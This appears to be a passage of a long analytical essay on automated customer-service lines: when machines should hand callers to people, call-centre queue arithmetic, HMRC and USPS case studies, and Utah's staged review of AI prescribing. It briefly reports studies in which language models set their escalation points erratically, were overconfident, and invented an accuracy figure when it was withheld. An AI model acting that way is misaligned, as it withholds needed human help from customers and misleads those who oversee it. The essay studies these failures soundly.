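Three years later the same two researchers tried the opposite. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, again used about 60,000 VoiceDialer calls but counted only the caller's time. Let *a* be the time she can expect to spend with the machine from here on and *w* the wait for an operator. If she stays, she spends *a* and then, with probability *p*, also *w*. Transferring her is quicker when *p* > 1 − *a*/*w*, which is the break-even rule with *K* = *a*, *H* = *w* and *F* = 0. Suppose she has 20 seconds of machine dialogue ahead of her:

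- With a wait of 20 seconds or less, she should always go straight to the operator.
- With a wait of 40 seconds, she should go if the machine has more than a 50% chance of failing.
- With a wait of two minutes, the figure is 83%.

Their simulation on held-out calls followed this pattern. When they assumed no wait, the rule gave an early transfer to every caller who had asked for an operator in the real call. The share of these callers transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve as they raised the assumed wait towards two minutes. Average call times fell at the 20, 40 and 60 second waits they tested in more detail.

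This differs greatly from the 1.5% in the company-cost version, and the biggest change between the two studies was whose costs the rule counted. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2007 simulation covered the whole call rather than just its first recognition, and it excluded callers who had hung up, who may be the people the machine served worst. It also treated operators' time as free, so an idle operator should take every call and the machine has no role until a queue forms. No company would run a line that way, but the result shows what callers' time alone would justify.

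Horvitz and Paek also sketched a fuller version, which no one tried on data. It puts a dollar value on the caller's time with the machine and in the queue and on her frustration with errors, then adds the costs of running the system, using an operator and losing a caller who hangs up. They suggested asking callers what they would pay to avoid a bad call. But the system's owner sets the values, including how much a caller's frustration counts, and the cost of a hang-up is the company's loss.

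Companies have some reason to care about callers' time, because irritated customers can leave, but taxpayers can't. The UK tax authority, HMRC, introduced automated telephony in 2013–14, expecting people to call less. They didn't, but in 2014–15 HMRC still released 5,600 staff from its personal tax operation to stay within budget. The average wait on its taxes helpline peaked at 34 minutes in October 2015. The National Audit Office (2016), in *The quality of service for personal taxpayers*, valued callers' time at £17 an hour, a figure HMRC accepted. The office estimated that the cost to callers rose from £63 million in 2012–13 to £97 million in 2015–16, an increase of £4 for every £1 HMRC saved on answering calls.

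Most of the cost to HMRC's callers came from understaffing, not a badly set escalation threshold, so it is only indirect evidence about handover. Still, this is a rare case in which someone has measured costs to both the organisation and its callers. HMRC's published estimate of the burden on taxpayers had left out their time on the phone. The National Audit Office recommended targets that weigh running costs against costs to customers. Waiting later increased. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), customers and their agents (such as accountants) spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to an adviser in 2022–23, up from 3.2 million in 2019–20. Advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls.

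The break-even rule can also include the customer's costs. Suppose her time is worth $24 an hour, staying with the machine takes two more minutes, and a transfer means a five-minute wait and a seven-and-a-half-minute call. These figures are invented, as is the $48 that she herself could lose in the last row.

| Costs counted | *H* | *K* | *F* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $5.91 | $0.30 | $2 | 0.71 |
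| The company's and the customer's time | $10.91 | $1.10 | $2 | 0.76 |
| The company's, the customer's time and her $48 loss | $10.91 | $1.10 | $50 | 0.16 |

Counting the customer's time raises the threshold slightly, because a staffed call takes longer than a couple of minutes with the machine. So taking customers seriously doesn't always mean transferring them sooner, and people with simple requests may be better off with the machine. The customer's own loss moves the threshold much further, and it is the cost that operators are least likely to see in their accounts.

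There is a worse problem. Like the earlier formula for the savings from self-service, the break-even rule assumes that customers persist, so it charges the company for a staffed call after every failure. If a share *g* of the callers whom the machine fails never reach a representative, the company's own threshold becomes

(*H* − *K*) / ((1 − *g*)*H* + *F*)

In the 2004 Microsoft figures, about 24% of the calls that didn't succeed were hang-ups. With *F* at $2, setting *g* to that share raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.86. If *g* is above about 39%, the threshold exceeds 1, and a company that counts only its own costs should never transfer anyone, even a caller it knows the machine will fail. In AT&T's test set, 181 of the 285 problematic calls, or 64%, ended with the caller hanging up or with the wrong task done, so no representative stepped in. Some of those people presumably called back,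 but a *g* above 39% is clearly plausible.

For a body whose customers can't leave, *F* may be close to zero. HMRC told Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts that it had no evidence that spells of poor service had reduced tax revenue. If that is right, then with the costs above, the body itself would lose money by transferring anyone once about 5% of failed callers gave up. The formula is sound in these cases, but the costs put into it are wrong. An operator that wants a defensible threshold has to include the customer's loss, and it should count callers who give up as if they had called back.

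### Giving the rule to a language model

In an AI agent, the model that talks to the customer can also be asked to judge when to hand over. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well language models do this. It uses the break-even rule without *K*, so the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error.

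Eight models predicted human decisions whose outcomes were already known, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a human. In most runs the prompt included an accuracy figure, for instance that a simple statistical rule was right for 91% of similar applicants. The results showed the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting without being told what an error would cost.

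The switching points varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini started acting on its predictions at about 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Two models escalated so readily that their fitted switching points were above 100%. With a staffed call at $5.91, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake did about $7 of extra harm, and GPT-5-nano as if it did about $60. An operator that swaps one model for another could therefore change its escalation threshold several-fold without intending to.

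The models also estimated *p* poorly. Without the accuracy figure, they were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. Average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but one model, Mixtral 8x7B, behaved as if its accuracy were 97%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias of this kind shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. A model that is 20 percentage points too confident and has a threshold of 0.10 will not hand over until the true chance of failure reaches 0.30.

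Telling the model the costs helped in some cases. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time without the ratio in the prompt and 63.9% with it. When it could also reason at length before answering, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio alone and to 87.1% with the ratio and more reasoning. These were not customer service tasks, and all eight models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the percentages will be out of date. The useful part for an operator is the test, which finds a model's switching point before it goes live.

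The best results came from training. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B (trained it further on examples) to read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in essentially every case, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But it relied on the prompt to supply *p*. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

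## The transfer and the queue behind it

An escalation threshold determines when the machine transfers a call to a representative. The caller's experience after that depends on how much of what she has already said reaches the representative, and on how many representatives are available.

### What goes with the caller

The simplest handover is a blind transfer, in which the system redirects the call to another line and drops out. VoiceXML includes this as a standard option, and the platform doesn't check whether anyone answers. A later version of the language added a transfer that keeps the caller connected if the other line is busy. The other common types pass on more:

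| Type of handover | What the representative knows at the start | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blind transfer | At most the caller's number and the line she came from | She starts again, and the call may reach nobody |
| Transfer with an introduction | What a colleague says about her before connecting the call | It takes up two people's time, and details drop out in the retelling |
| On-screen record | Her account, her menu choices and what she keyed in | It holds only what the system understood |
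| Scheduled callback | Any of the above, with time to read it first | She may miss the call |

The widow told her late husband's phone company "It's about my husband's phone" and then "He died last month". The recogniser matched neither sentence, so the representative's screen might show a phone number and a string of errors. An AI agent improves on the phone menu because it keeps a transcript and can pass on both sentences.

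A transcript takes time to read, though, so operators also pass on summaries. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes the handover in three products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper found no evidence in any of the three that the representative had understood the case.

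Summaries can also mislead the representative. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that system logs are precise but cover only part of a task, while people's own reports capture the purpose but leave things out and misremember. An AI-written summary could have the gaps of both. If the AI agent misunderstood the customer, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding, and a representative who trusts it has less reason to ask the customer. It seems safer to send the summary with the transcript and a log of what the AI agent did, such as issuing a refund.

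There is little evidence on how having to repeat themselves affects callers. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists never having to repeat oneself as a design principle but doesn't measure its effect. The nearest field figures come from Postal Service surveys in the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Improving the Customer Experience with USPS Customer Care Centers* (2018). In those surveys, 35% of callers who used only the automated line said they had to repeat options or selections. Among those who reached a representative, second-time callers were 3.8% less satisfied than first-time callers, other things equal, while solving the problem raised satisfaction by 14%. Repeating a menu choice to a machine, or calling twice, is different from explaining the same problem to a second listener. An operator could measure the effect of repeating an explanation directly by hiding the on-screen record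 from representatives on a random half of calls.

### How fast a queue grows

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published the standard formula for telephone waits in 1917. Call centres still use it, under the name Erlang C, to decide how many people to roster. It needs the number of calls per hour, the average call length in minutes (*m*) and the number of representatives (*N*). The load, *L*, is the calls per hour times *m* / 60, which is the number of representatives the calls would keep busy on average. Then:

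- *S* is the sum of *L*^*k* / *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *N* − 1.
- *T* is (*L*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *L*).
- The chance that a caller has to wait is *T* / (*S* + *T*).
- The mean wait, counting those who don't wait at all, is that chance times *m* / (*N* − *L*).

Suppose 12 representatives take 6-minute calls and the machine hands over 100 callers an hour. The load is 10, *S* is about 15,348 and *T* about 12,526, so 45% of callers wait. The mean wait is 0.45 × 6 / 2, or about 1.3 minutes. Adding more handovers changes the picture quickly:

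| Handovers per hour | Load | Share of callers who wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 45% | 1.3 minutes |
| 110 | 11.0 | 69% | 4.2 minutes |
| 115 | 11.5 | 84% | 10.1 minutes |
| 120 | 12.0 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 100 to 115 handovers makes the wait more than seven times as long, because spare capacity shrinks from two representatives to half of one. An operator could cause that increase by lowering its escalation threshold slightly.

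Paek and Horvitz's queue term allows for this. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the same effect by assigning each escalation a fixed cost for the human's work plus a congestion cost that can rise more steeply as the queue lengthens. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the level of automation and the use of human capacity as one decision. I think that is right, and an operator that tunes its AI agent in one department and sets its staff roster in another is likely to get both wrong.

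By the same formula, if an on-screen record of the caller's details saved one minute of each 6-minute call, the mean wait at 115 handovers an hour would drop from 10 minutes to about 45 seconds. The one-minute saving is an invented figure, but even a much smaller one would shorten waits on a busy line.

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that call lengths follow a particular random pattern (many short, a few very long), that any representative can take any call in order of arrival, and that nobody hangs up. In practice, some callers hang up during a 10-minute wait, which shortens the queue, so the formula overstates the wait on an overloaded line. *Telephone Call Centers*, a tutorial by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes traditional models of this kind as very useful but fundamentally limited.

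A variant called Erlang A assumes each caller will wait only so long, but also that those who hang up never call back. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) built a model in which callers ring back, and fitted it to four Missouri call centres that handle food aid. Applicants there have to complete an interview and can lose the benefit if they miss it, so many keep trying. The centre with the most calls had 52 staff. To keep its mean wait under a minute, it would need 194 staff according to their model and 125 according to Erlang A.

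Across the four centres, Erlang A fell short on that target by 0% to 75%. The largest gap was at the centre with the fewest calls, where Erlang A fitted the real waits very badly. The data did not record redials, so Daw and colleagues had to try a range of plausible redial rates, which makes the direction of the error more certain than its size.

### The Postal Service's missing representatives

In fiscal 2017 the US Postal Service's customer lines received 60.7 million calls, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General. Callers tried to reach a representative in 19 million of them. Only 11.5 million succeeded, and the average wait was over 13 minutes. Another 7.6 million hung up in the queue, and at times the wait came close to two hours.

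A phone line's queue can get much worse even when automation handles most of the growth in calls. During this period, the automated system handled 7.5 million more calls than in the year before, while representatives answered slightly fewer and queue abandonment nearly doubled.

The Postal Service aimed to answer 80% of calls within 40 seconds and had about 1,300 representatives. One of its managers estimated that it needed more than 500 more. The inspector general's staff used an online Erlang calculator and got 600 more, or about 1,900 in all. Their inputs make the estimate fairly easy to follow:

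1. A typical day brought 60,000 calls over 12 hours, at 463 seconds each, which is a load of about 643.
2. Keeping representatives busy for no more than 85% of their time takes about 757 people on the phones.
3. Allowing 35% for holidays, sickness and training raises that to about 1,160.
4. The rest presumably comes from covering a 12-hour day with shorter shifts.

The estimate may be somewhat high. The figure of 60,000 calls a day matches about 19 million attempts a year, so someone who hung up and rang back was probably counted twice. But there was clearly a shortage, since filling every authorised post would have brought the total to only 1,533 staff.

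Staffing also didn't match the calls coming in. Specialist representatives made up 53% of the workforce, but specialist calls were only 15% of the total. These representatives took ordinary calls when they had no specialist ones, yet on one day in January 2018 at the Wichita centre, ordinary callers waited about 18 minutes and specialist callers under 3. Even if a handover rule transfers a caller at the right time, it can still send them to the wrong queue.

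The inspector general made four recommendations:

- Check whether clearer package-tracking messages were reducing unnecessary calls.
- Offer callbacks more widely.
- Draw up a staffing plan to shorten waits.
- Set up a way to keep representatives informed about, and trained on, product changes.

The first recommendation matters because one change in the wording of a tracking message in July 2017 had brought 12,000 to 15,000 extra calls. Management accepted the first three but said that staffing was not the only solution. It rejected the fourth because it believed its existing processes were enough. The USPS Office of Inspector General now lists all four as closed.

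### The calls that are left

Automation usually takes the easy calls first, so the calls that still reach a person are longer on average. On the Postal Service's lines, a ZIP code request took a representative 6 minutes 4 seconds and a "Where is my stuff?" call took 8 minutes 36 seconds, so automating only ZIP code requests would raise the average length of the remaining calls.

In the earlier example, 12 representatives handle 100 calls an hour averaging 6 minutes. If a new AI agent takes over 30 of those calls, all balance enquiries lasting 3 minutes, the remaining 70 average nearly 7.3 minutes and the load is 8.5. A manager who assumes that they still average 6 minutes would calculate a load of 7 and cut the team to 9, expecting a mean wait of about 1.2 minutes. The actual mean wait would be about 12 minutes. Bringing it back to about a minute takes 11 representatives, so automating 30%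 of the calls saves one post instead of the three the manager planned on.

According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, as customers moved online. The average call lengthened by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, so total handling time fell by only 6%. Planners who assumed that calls would stay the same length would have expected a 22% fall.

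The National Audit Office attributed part of the increase to simpler queries moving online and tax affairs becoming more complex. It also suggested that advisers may have become less efficient, or that callers may have raised more issues once they finally got through. HMRC struggled to separate these causes. The 22% partly reflects calls that HMRC failed to answer, so automation explains only part of the drop.

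Calls can also get harder because the machine has already failed at them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. A random group of them supervised an AI agent on simple chats and took over when necessary, while the others handled every chat themselves. The table compares the chats that changed hands with similar ones that a person handled throughout:

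| Why the worker took over | Increase in chat length |
|---|---|
| The worker decided to step in | 9.5% |
| Software flagged a problem the AI agent could not solve | 19.1% |
| Software flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 40.8% |

The last group also did worst in other ways. Those handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then sent fewer messages and took less initiative. These customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back about the same issue within seven days.

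These figures include the time customers spent with the AI agent, so they don't measure the extra work for staff. The chats that needed rescuing were probably also harder in ways the matching didn't account for. But each worker was already assigned to the chat and could follow it from the start, so a queue or a lost record is unlikely to explain the result, and passing on the full context does not undo the effects of a late handover.

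Automating a given share of contacts may therefore reduce staff costs by a smaller share. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of human and chatbot channels, finds that a company that adds a chatbot need not reduce staffing, and may instead have its representatives give better service. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in which only 21% had cut staff because of AI, by 16.7% on average. One reason could be that the remaining calls are harder, although there are many other possible explanations.

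### Waiting, callbacks and closed lines

Callers can make a better choice if they know how long the wait will be. In 2023, HMRC began telling callers to its key helplines the previous day's average wait, which is a poor guide if waits vary widely within a day. A live estimate is simple to calculate. If calls last *m* minutes on average and all *N* representatives are busy, a call ends every *m* / *N* minutes on average, so a caller with *k* people ahead can expect to wait (*k* + 1) × *m* / *N* minutes. With 12 representatives, 6-minute calls and nine people ahead, the expected wait is 5 minutes.

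*Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* (2016) found that, in a call centre with two priority classes, the messages callers heard about their wait affected when they hung up. An operator that starts announcing waits should therefore expect its abandonment figures to change, and should check whether callers who hang up get help some other way.

A callback lets the customer hang up without losing her turn. In the system from HappyFox, a help-desk software company, she presses 1 to keep her place. When her turn comes, the software alerts a representative, and once the representative accepts, it dials her and connects the two. The Postal Service handled 25–30% of its daily calls by callback, at 40 cents each. Those calls were about a minute shorter because representatives didn't have to calm people who had been on hold. Some of the difference may come from the kind of caller who accepts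 a callback, but if being on hold does make calls longer, those longer calls add to the wait for other callers.

*Don't Call Us, We'll Call You* (Hathaway, Emadi and Deshpande, 2021) used call data from a US commercial bank to estimate how callers weigh waiting on hold against being called back. A minute waiting for a callback bothered them much less than a minute on hold, but when the expected waits were the same, they generally preferred to stay on the line. In simulations, holding the caller's place or calling back within a short window reduced the burden of waiting, and postponing calls during temporary congestion let the centre serve more people. It makes sense to offer a callback as a choice and to state a time for it.

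Callbacks move work to a quieter hour, so they can't make up for a permanent shortage of staff. The Postal Service switched off callbacks when the wait passed 75 or 90 minutes, so callers lost the option on the days with the longest waits. It also stopped offering them for its four most popular call types at 3 p.m. Eastern time so that staff could clear the backlog before their shifts ended.

Keeping the customer's place matters after a wrong transfer too. HMRC transferred about 9% of calls in 2023–24 because they had reached the wrong team. If such a caller joins the back of a second queue, she has to wait again because of the system's mistake. It is fairer to base her place on when she first asked for a person. An AI agent could go further by putting her in the queue as soon as she asks and collecting her details while she waits. Both ideas follow from how queues work, but they need testing.

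The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody is available. HMRC played a busy message to callers who had waited 70 minutes, then cut them off. That happened to 6,875 calls in 2022–23 and to 43,690 in the first 11 months of 2023–24. An operator that cannot answer within a set time should at least say so at the start, take the caller's number and commit to a time to call back.

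A California rule will make this more pressing. From January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), it will require companies to provide a person within 15 minutes of a request or schedule one within a business day. In the Erlang C example, the share of callers who wait longer than 15 minutes rises from about 0.3% at 100 handovers an hour to about 24% at 115.

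Outside opening hours, a phone menu typically plays a fixed recording. An AI agent that composes its own replies can tell a customer that it is connecting her to a colleague when nobody is on duty. The operator should therefore let the agent offer a transfer only after the software has checked that someone is on duty, and should give it a fallback, such as booking a callback or giving out an emergency number for stolen cards.

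## Human help in the background and phased introduction

A transfer costs the operator a full staffed call and may leave the customer in a queue. Operators can use people more sparingly, in three roles between full automation and full transfer:

| Role | What the person sees or hears | Time to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden listener | One unclear answer and a list of likely meanings | A few seconds | Staff waiting idle for the next recording |
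| Person who takes over | The whole conversation so far | Seconds | Someone has to follow the conversation |
| Reviewer afterwards | The full record, including what the machine did | Days or weeks | Mistakes reach customers before anyone sees them |

### Hidden listeners

The best-known hidden listeners work for Interactions, an American company that runs automated phone lines for other businesses. When its speech recogniser has low confidence in an answer because of noise, an accent or a complicated request, the system sends the short recording to a person the company calls an intent analyst. The analyst never speaks to the caller or hears the whole call. According to *IVR Gets Undercover Help*, a Speech Technology article by a consultant who has installed the product and promotes it, the analyst picks from the most likely matches shown on a screen.

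In Cloran's *Apparatus and method for processing service interactions*, an Interactions patent, the human analyst enters only what the caller wants, and the computer chooses the reply. Several analysts can interpret the same recording to check each other's work.

Interactions says analysts step in on "rare occasions" and only describes the confidence threshold as "high enough", without giving a number for either. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredient for Achieving 97% IVA Intent Accuracy*, the company advertises 97% accuracy in identifying what callers want, but this is weak evidence because the company sells the system.

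A 2018 patent, *Automated speech recognition proxy system for natural language understanding*, describes a system that chooses between machine and human recognition using confidence thresholds and the number of analysts free. Availability matters because the caller is waiting in silence. If ten analysts each spend five seconds on a recording, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 0.4 seconds at 84 recordings a minute, but about 8 seconds at 114. Past that point the system has to accept less certain machine results or ask callers to repeat themselves.

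Hidden listening is cheap when it works. The Postal Service's $5.91 for a package-tracking call of about eight and a half minutes comes to roughly 70 cents a minute, so five seconds of an analyst's time costs about 6 cents. If idle time doubles that cost, the analyst corrects nine mishearings in ten, and each uncorrected one makes the call fail and does $2 of extra harm, then asking the analyst pays off once the chance of a mishearing exceeds about 2%. The equivalent threshold for a full transfer was 71%, so an operator with hidden listeners should call on them far more readily than it transfers callers.

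The product took a long time to find buyers. Microsoft bought a rival, Unveil Technologies, in 2005 and withdrew Unveil's version, and at least two other firms failed to sell theirs. Interactions was still using analysts in 2025, according to its *Human side of ai eBook*. At the hotel company Hyatt, according to CustomerThink, hidden staff help the system collect the details of a stay before a representative completes the booking.

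This design corrects errors in recognizing what the caller said. An AI agent can recognize every word and still invent a refund policy, so a hidden helper would need to check its reply, or its action on the account, before it takes effect. The helper would have to read some of the conversation, which takes longer than picking from a list. Such checks may be practical for a large refund but not for every sentence.

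### Taking over and reviewing afterwards

A human in the background has to follow the conversation closely enough to know when to take over. Assigning one listener to each phone call saves no labour, so AT&T's monitoring made sense only during a trial. Chat takes less labour to supervise because one person can watch several conversations, but the late handovers on Taobao show that a supervisor can easily step in after the customer has lost patience.

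A reviewer has time to read everything and can check a claim against the company's records. Reviews also help train the speech recogniser. Interactions' analysts label recordings, and *Automated speech recognition system for natural language understanding* (Yeracaris, Dreher and Gray, 2013) describes training the recogniser on each recording paired with the meaning the analyst chose. But by the time a reviewer finds a wrong answer, the customer has already received it. Reviewing afterwards therefore suits mistakes the company can undo, such as wrongly refusing a refund, much better than mistakes that are hard to undo, such as paying a fraudster.

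### How speech systems went live

Designers often start with a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The test shows what callers will say before anyone has built a recogniser, but it shows little about recognition errors because the person understands nearly everything. The system therefore also needs a trial on real calls. Suhm and colleagues did this safely in their field study of open questions by sending only about 4% of callers to the speech system.

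BBN based its whole sales and deployment process for Call Director, its call router, on recordings of live calls. Suhm explained in Speech Technology that BBN's staff followed each call from the first prompt into the conversation with a representative, because only from that conversation could they tell whether the caller had reached the right place. Statistics from separate teams of representatives miss callers who got lost before reaching anyone. The recordings also showed what share of all calls to the line each reason for calling accounted for, which put an upper limit on what automating that kind of call could save.

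Natarajan and colleagues say this process can be used to make the business case, tune the router and prove the benefit. They estimate that each misrouted call avoided saves two to four minutes, which could be worth millions of dollars a year to a centre with several million calls. The dollar estimate looks optimistic for most centres. If a quarter of five million calls were misrouted before, cutting misrouted calls by 28% and saving three minutes on each would save about $0.7 million at the Postal Service's cost per minute.

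A working system can also get worse after a change. The University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas introduced a speech system in 2001 to answer its main number and connect callers by name. According to Speech Technology's *UT Southwestern Medical Center Routes Calls Using Speech*, the system replaced 12 full-time operators, and the centre's speech applications completed about 90% of calls on average. When the centre moved the system to a new platform, completion fell to 72%. After a month of rewording prompts and tuning, it had risen to 84%, and the centre expected it to pass 90% within another month.

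The share of calls that failed had nearly tripled, from about 10% to 28%. A pilot on 100 calls would almost certainly have shown this, since about 28 would have failed instead of 10. The centre did run usability tests for its separate billing line, using employees who were often patients too. It reworded prompts and added synonyms as a result, but through monitoring after launch it found more prompts that needed the same changes.

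An operator that swaps the model behind an AI agent is making a similar change. It should again limit the agent to a small share of contacts, and it needs enough staff to handle the rest while it fixes problems. That is difficult for a company that has already replaced its staff, and some companies have had to reverse that decision.

### Utah's staged pilots

Medicine offers a current example of phased introduction, with higher stakes than most customer service. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health, a New York company, begin a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions, and the system rates the acne and chooses a treatment. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, and any patient can ask for a doctor at any time.

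Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI system issues them for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser instead told KSL, for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the second stage covers roughly 500 further patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the final sample is drawn monthly and is at least 10%.

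The state's rules contain several things a customer service operator could copy:

- The pilot can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the AI system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stop", meaning a condition that must send the patient to a person.
- Missing a target stops the advance, whatever the timetable.
- A serious adverse event or critical system failure brings back full human review.
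- The company must treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and agreements are written so that it gains nothing by escalating less.

A change of the underlying model is not among the listed events that bring back full review. UT Southwestern's experience suggests it should be.

### What a run of clean cases can show

If reviewers check *n* cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

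| Cases reviewed, no failures found | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Over 99.9% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Nolla's first 100 patients will therefore reveal a common fault but will probably miss one that affects one patient in a thousand. Nolla's adviser also cited more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand, but he did not say how many failed. If none had, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%, but it would apply to real patients only if they resembled the test cases.

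The rule also applies separately to each kind of case. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of patients who sign up are pregnant. The first 100 patients would then include about two pregnant patients. Missing neither pregnancy is compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%, and missing none of the ten or so among 500 patients would lower that only to about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for numbers this small, so these figures come from the full formula.) A company whose AI agent gets one fraud report in every hundred contacts has the same problem. It should review every fraud report it can find, or test with staged ones, rather than rely on a random sample.

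Utah had to correct the review requirement in its earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The pilot originally advanced to the next stage after physicians had checked 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. This is a clear improvement, although a rarely prescribed medicine within a group may still get few checks.

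Meeting an agreement target is weaker evidence than an error-free run. If the 95% target applied to just 100 cases, an AI system that physicians would disagree with 7% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of passing. Utah's pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, is stricter. It requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But an agreement target counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. The ban on missed hard stops partly makes up for this.

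Once humans review only a sample of cases, rare failures can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose Nolla reaches 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them. If one prescription in a thousand is wrong, the sample has about a 10% chance of including a wrong one in any month, and about a 70% chance over a year. By then about 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Checking weekly instead of monthly can reveal a problem sooner, but it doesn't improve the odds of finding one unless physicians review more cases in total. Complaints can expose some of the errors the sample misses when the harm is obvious to the patient. They help much less when an AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she isn't owed a refund, because she may never find out.

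### Checking when errors are rare

All these figures assume that reviewers notice every failure in the cases they check. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and 500 apparently clean cases show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of failures together miss only 9%, as long as they don't tend to overlook the same hard cases.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers keep noticing errors when errors are uncommon. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which drew on data that journalists obtained, reports that Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026 and that its AI system completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97% agreement between the system and doctors. Reviewers still flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in each case both physicians disagreed with the AI system. Those 13 would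 be 0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% of the renewals the AI system completed, so the reviewers were not approving everything. The data cannot show how many errors the physicians missed.

The evidence on the other side comes partly from AT&T's monitored trial, where the machine did the wrong task about as often as the listening representative took over. Errors were common on that line, so she probably had trouble recognising them, because the machine sounded as if the call was going well. Research on baggage screening and similar tasks has also long found that people tend to miss more of the events they are watching for when those events are rare. With an AI agent that is fluent and usually right, errors are rare and the call can sound fine when they happen.

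The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made a related objection to Utah's pilots, arguing that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reported. This reply answers the worry about the first stage but not about later stages.

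Choosing cases by low confidence, as Interactions does, makes errors less rare among the cases people review. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong and the system flags the least certain 5%, which contain half the errors. Reviewers then find an error in one recording out of ten, often enough to stay alert. But they never see the other half of the errors, and Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's router showed that a system can make many more mistakes without becoming less confident. An operator therefore needs to review a random sample as well as the flagged cases, with extra checks on the most serious topics. It can also put known mistakes into the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. Otherwise, a low error count could mean either that the AI agent is reliable or that the reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes.

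## What the containment rate counts

Checking conversations takes staff time, so many operators judge an automated line by a figure that the phone system can produce unaided:

containment rate = (calls received − calls transferred to a representative) / calls received

*Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists the containment rate among the most common measures in the industry, because containment directly saves money. It cites a case study by the research firm Forrester that valued a 25% containment rate at over $13 million over three years. Academic researchers rarely analyse the measure, partly because most laboratory systems have no staff to transfer users to.

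The formula leaves out whether the caller got what she wanted. Suppose five people phone about a missing parcel and none of them reaches a representative:

- One hears that the parcel is at her local post office and collects it.
- One can't find the right menu option and gives up.
- One loses her mobile signal halfway through.
- One hears that the parcel has arrived, believes it and stops looking, although the carrier left it at the wrong house.
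- One abandons the phone and writes to the company online, where a representative answers her.

The line has a containment rate of 100% but has solved only one problem. The last caller still took up staff time, in another department.

Repeat calls inflate the containment rate further. A caller who hangs up at the menu three times and reaches a person on the fourth try adds four calls and one transfer, a containment rate of 75%. If the operator makes the menu more confusing and she needs six tries, the rate for her calls rises to 83%.

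The containment rate is useful because it is easy to collect, is available immediately, and helps operators estimate how many calls will reach their representatives. It becomes a problem when operators treat it as the measure of how well the machine serves people.

### The Postal Service's 78%

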